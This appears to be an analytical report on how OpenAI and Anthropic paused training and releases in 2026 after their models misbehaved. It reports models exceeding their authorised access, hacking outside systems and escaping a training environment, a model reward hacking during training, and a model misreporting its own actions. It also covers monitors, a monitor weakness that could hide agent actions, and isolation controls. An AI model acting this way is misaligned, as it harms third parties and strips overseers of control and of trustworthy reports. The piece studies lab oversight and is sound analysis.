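In July, after its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models on research jobs that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then checked the remaining jobs one at a time before letting them restart. OpenAI said on 18 August that it had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued.

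A further reason to stop came on 7 August, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had committed the company to pausing development at that level. This is the only stop in 2026 for which a lab publicly cited a written threshold.

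OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls. The company decides for itself which safeguards are adequate, and it listed the new controls in the same post as the finding, so outsiders cannot tell whether the threshold stopped anything that OpenAI would otherwise have continued.

OpenAI at least acted before it was certain of the Critical rating. It confirmed the rating in a post on 1 September, in which it also judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. The model went on sale two days later as GPT-6 Astra, according to the Chinese outlet 钛媒体's *GPT-6.2 Astra终于上线，从PPT做到发动机*.

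The incident seems to have mattered more than the threshold, because it came first. In the days before the Astra announcement, OpenAI staff at a security conference were already describing slower testing. TechSpot noted that the company never said when the slowdown began. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but its post of 18 August lists the incident first among the reasons for them.

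OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting stricter requirements in place for isolating and monitoring training. Four days later, it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. It justified releasing Astra mainly with its own tests. In one, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests that used tricks to get past its training, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Another tested whether a model would attack nearby security systems instead of doing a very hard task. Astra never tried to, while GPT-5.6 Sol did in 56% of cases when its usual safeguards were off.

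These large improvements suggest that OpenAI used the time well, but the company chose the tests and decided what score was good enough. It also gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities at first, which reduced the harm a mistake could do.

### What Anthropic stopped without saying so

On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused some of its own work for several weeks after incidents it had reported in late July. The pause had therefore almost certainly begun before the Axios article appeared.

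In those incidents, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during outside cybersecurity tests. The UK's AI Security Institute then reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a test the institute ran. Anthropic suspended outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly suspended internal ones. It also stopped training unreleased models in the riskier reinforcement learning environments.

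Anthropic restarted most of this work after building a monitor that can block a suspicious action, end the task and alert a person. Some high-risk environments were to stay closed until someone reviewed them by hand. That is an enforced default, although Anthropic can change it.

The same post disclosed two earlier decisions. In February Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. It required each repaired environment to pass a new review before reuse. Even so, reviewers sometimes dismissed real problems as false alarms, so faulty environments stayed in use too long.

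That spring, Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer. The company kept selling its existing models throughout.

### OpenAI's second pause

On 20 September an OpenAI model in training got out of its restricted environment and contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. Five days later OpenAI announced that it had stopped training and testing its most capable models, and had stopped running them with tools. TechSpot reported that OpenAI would restart only after checking its fixes and trying again to break them. OpenAI abandoned the affected model's training run and planned to start a new one.

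OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* that the company expected to have to "hit pause" again. Altman said the same day that the Hugging Face incident was still the most severe OpenAI had seen. The company therefore stopped more of its work in September than after the Hugging Face incident, over something less serious, either because it had become more careful or because it was under more pressure.

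OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, at most 11 days after the model's escape and six days after the announcement. It did not disclose this until 23 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For three weeks, anyone relying on its public statements would have thought the pause was still in force.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its training environments. It had kept a few outside connections for tasks such as logging, and the agents found weaknesses in nearly all of them. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and cut its most advanced models off from the internet during training. It plans to keep them offline until it has adequate safeguards, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练，但切断互联网防止意外* (2026), which drew on a Bloomberg report. This restriction has outlasted the pause and may prove more useful than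 the pause itself.

No outsider had to approve the restart. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, disclosed in October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

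### The withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

Three days after announcing its second pause, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reported. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh this against the model's unauthorised behaviour.

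Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two tests, one of whether it stayed within what users had authorised and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done. Comparing a model with its predecessor stops a lab from getting worse, but it would let through a model only slightly better than an unsafe one.

The Associated Press called OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra a delay. CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) that OpenAI had chosen not to release the model, and Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, called it a cancellation. OpenAI kept selling GPT-6 Astra and later released two smaller models in the 6.1 family, Sol and Terra.

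### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have announced a comparable stop in 2026. When Anthropic disclosed its August pause, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, counted Anthropic as only the second leading lab to do so, after OpenAI. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) listed Meta, along with Anthropic, among the companies that had disclosed hacks by their own models.

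The three companies may have kept going, or they may have stopped without telling anyone. Anthropic waited six months to mention the training it discarded in February, so their silence is weak evidence either way.

### Who decided, and what it cost

| | Mythos Preview | OpenAI's first pause | Anthropic's August pause | OpenAI's second pause | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Its hacking ability | The Hugging Face incident, then Astra's hacking ability | Unauthorised actions during outside tests | A model's escape during training | Poor results on two safety tests |
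| **What stopped** | General release | Some training and testing, and some use of tools | Hacking tests and higher-risk training | Training, testing and use of tools for the most capable models | Release of this model |
| **What continued** | Use by partners and staff | Smaller runs, other research and products | Other training and products | Products | Sales of GPT-6 Astra and release of smaller models |
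| **Who decided** | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| **Written threshold or veto** | None cited | A threshold, for Astra only | None cited | None cited | None cited |
| **How long** | Until a safer version in June | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest run | Several weeks | At most 11 days | Seven weeks until GPT-6.2 Astra |
| **What allowed work to resume** | A safer version | Tighter isolation, more monitoring and evidence of better behaviour | A new monitor and tighter isolation | Fixes, attempts to break them, and no internet access | A new model |
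| **Cost** | Not public | "Great cost", with no total | Not public | Not public | Not public |

Both companies' posts use "we" throughout and do not name the person or body that made the final decision. Anthropic credits its security team with starting the work in April, and the Associated Press attributed the GPT-6.1 decision to concerns that OpenAI's researchers raised, so staff who worry about safety seem to have had some influence.

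OpenAI's safety committee had the power to block GPT-6.1 Astra and may have done so in private, but outsiders can't tell whether it did or whether executives made the decision alone. If the committee blocked the model, management would have needed its agreement to release it later, whereas executives could have reversed their own decision the following week.

The costs are also hard to estimate. Experts told Forlini that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate the Hugging Face incident, but that excludes idle chips, engineers' time and lost sales. Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate of the cost of idle chips. The company spent $9.7 billion on computing to develop future models in the first half of 2026, or about $370 million a week. If a pause left a tenth of that capacity unused for four weeks, Anthropic would waste about $150 million,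 which it could easily afford because that is less than 1% of its third-quarter revenue. Leaving all of the capacity idle for six months would waste the whole $9.7 billion and give customers time to leave.

### Will labs stop without binding rules?

Labs can hold back when no rule requires it and no embarrassing incident has prompted them. Anthropic did so when it discarded training in February, froze its training environments in April, limited the release of Mythos Preview and delayed its next training run in November. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results, although it was already under heavy criticism by then.

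However, most of these decisions also served the company. A model that cheats in training is a worse product, and one that deceives its users will annoy customers. An AI agent that breaks into another company exposes its developer to lawsuits and investigations. A lab that expects more harm than gain for itself will hold back without any constraint, so these cases give little evidence of what it would do if going ahead were profitable and most of the danger fell on other people.

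Mythos Preview comes closest to that harder case. Its hacking ability threatened outsiders more than it threatened Anthropic, and a general release would probably have made a lot of money, so this is the best evidence that a lab will give up revenue for other people's safety. But Anthropic let selected partners use the model and released a safer version within a few months.

The short pauses also weaken Anthropic's argument against stopping alone. In August, Altman wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra within weeks and did not obviously lose its place among the leading labs. A lab can evidently stop on its own for two weeks, but neither company has tried stopping for six months, so it is still unknown whether a lab could.

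The case that these decisions were discretionary is much stronger. Each company chose what to stop, set its own conditions for restarting and judged whether it had met them. OpenAI can also rewrite the only written threshold that either company cited. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that on the day OpenAI announced its two-week pause, it said it was revising the Preparedness Framework because models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds. The revision could make the rules stricter, and OpenAI said it wanted them to cover more of the training process, but it could also make the rules easier to satisfy just as they begin to apply.

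Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called the pauses "a good first step". But he told Nolan that the industry needed pacing that outsiders could predict and verify, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". His objection applies even to a sincere pause, because rivals cannot plan around a stop that might end next week and legislators cannot assume that the company will stop next time.

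### Publicity and scarce chips

Both companies had reasons to look careful. They were reportedly preparing trillion-dollar stock market listings, and many of their employees had recently signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement. TechSpot asked how much a threat from Senator Bernie Sanders had influenced OpenAI's first pause. Gizmodo argued that both companies could appear to be champions of safety without taking much initiative.

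Publicity cannot explain everything. Anthropic kept quiet about its February and April decisions for months, and said nothing about its August pause while OpenAI was getting attention for its own. A company that paused mainly for show would have announced it sooner. Publicity better explains OpenAI's second pause, which the company announced within hours of bad news and ended without telling the public. But OpenAI had found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, while testing its defences, and it may have stayed silent about resuming training for three weeks because it was waiting for a corrected version before publishing.

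OpenAI did pause, even if it did so to protect its reputation. If that was the reason, the pause shows that public criticism can make a company less willing to continue. Critics cannot rely on this, though, because public attention fades and a company can restart in private.

A shortage of computing power might also have encouraged Anthropic to limit Mythos Preview to a few partners, because a large model uses a lot of chips for every customer. Anthropic relied on about $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter, which suggests that capacity was tight by then, but doesn't show that it was too tight for a general release in April.

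A chip shortage is a poor explanation for the training pauses. OpenAI spent heavily on computing to search for weaknesses in its systems and to monitor its models. The pauses may have freed some chips for customers, but the safety work that followed used many more chips than before.

### What GPT-6.2 Astra does and does not show

The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra did not commit OpenAI to stop making its best model more capable. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after it confirmed that decision. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reported that, by OpenAI's account, the new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

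OpenAI also did not give up much revenue. Customers could still buy GPT-6 Astra during those seven weeks, so OpenAI lost only the sales an upgrade would have added. It would have lost far more by withdrawing its leading model or having no strong model on sale. The decision therefore does not show what OpenAI would do if a serious fault affected every model it could offer.

A release gate is meant to send a model back for repair, and seven weeks may be enough to retrain one, so the quick replacement does not show that the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra were trivial or that safety was an excuse. GPT-6.2 Astra costs less to run, so it is also possible that OpenAI skipped GPT-6.1 Astra because it was too expensive to run. Nobody outside the company can check this without knowing what GPT-6.1 Astra would have cost.

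OpenAI added stricter safeguards against hacking to the new model and warned that they might interfere with some legitimate security research, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026). Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that early testers complained that the model got stuck in loops and stopped before finishing tasks. GPT-6.1 Astra had been too persistent, so OpenAI may have overcorrected, although ordinary bugs could cause the same problems.

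OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements. Late changes can fix faults or introduce new ones after the safety tests are over. To judge whether the gate worked, outsiders would need the final version's results on the two tests that GPT-6.1 Astra did badly on, preferably from someone other than OpenAI.
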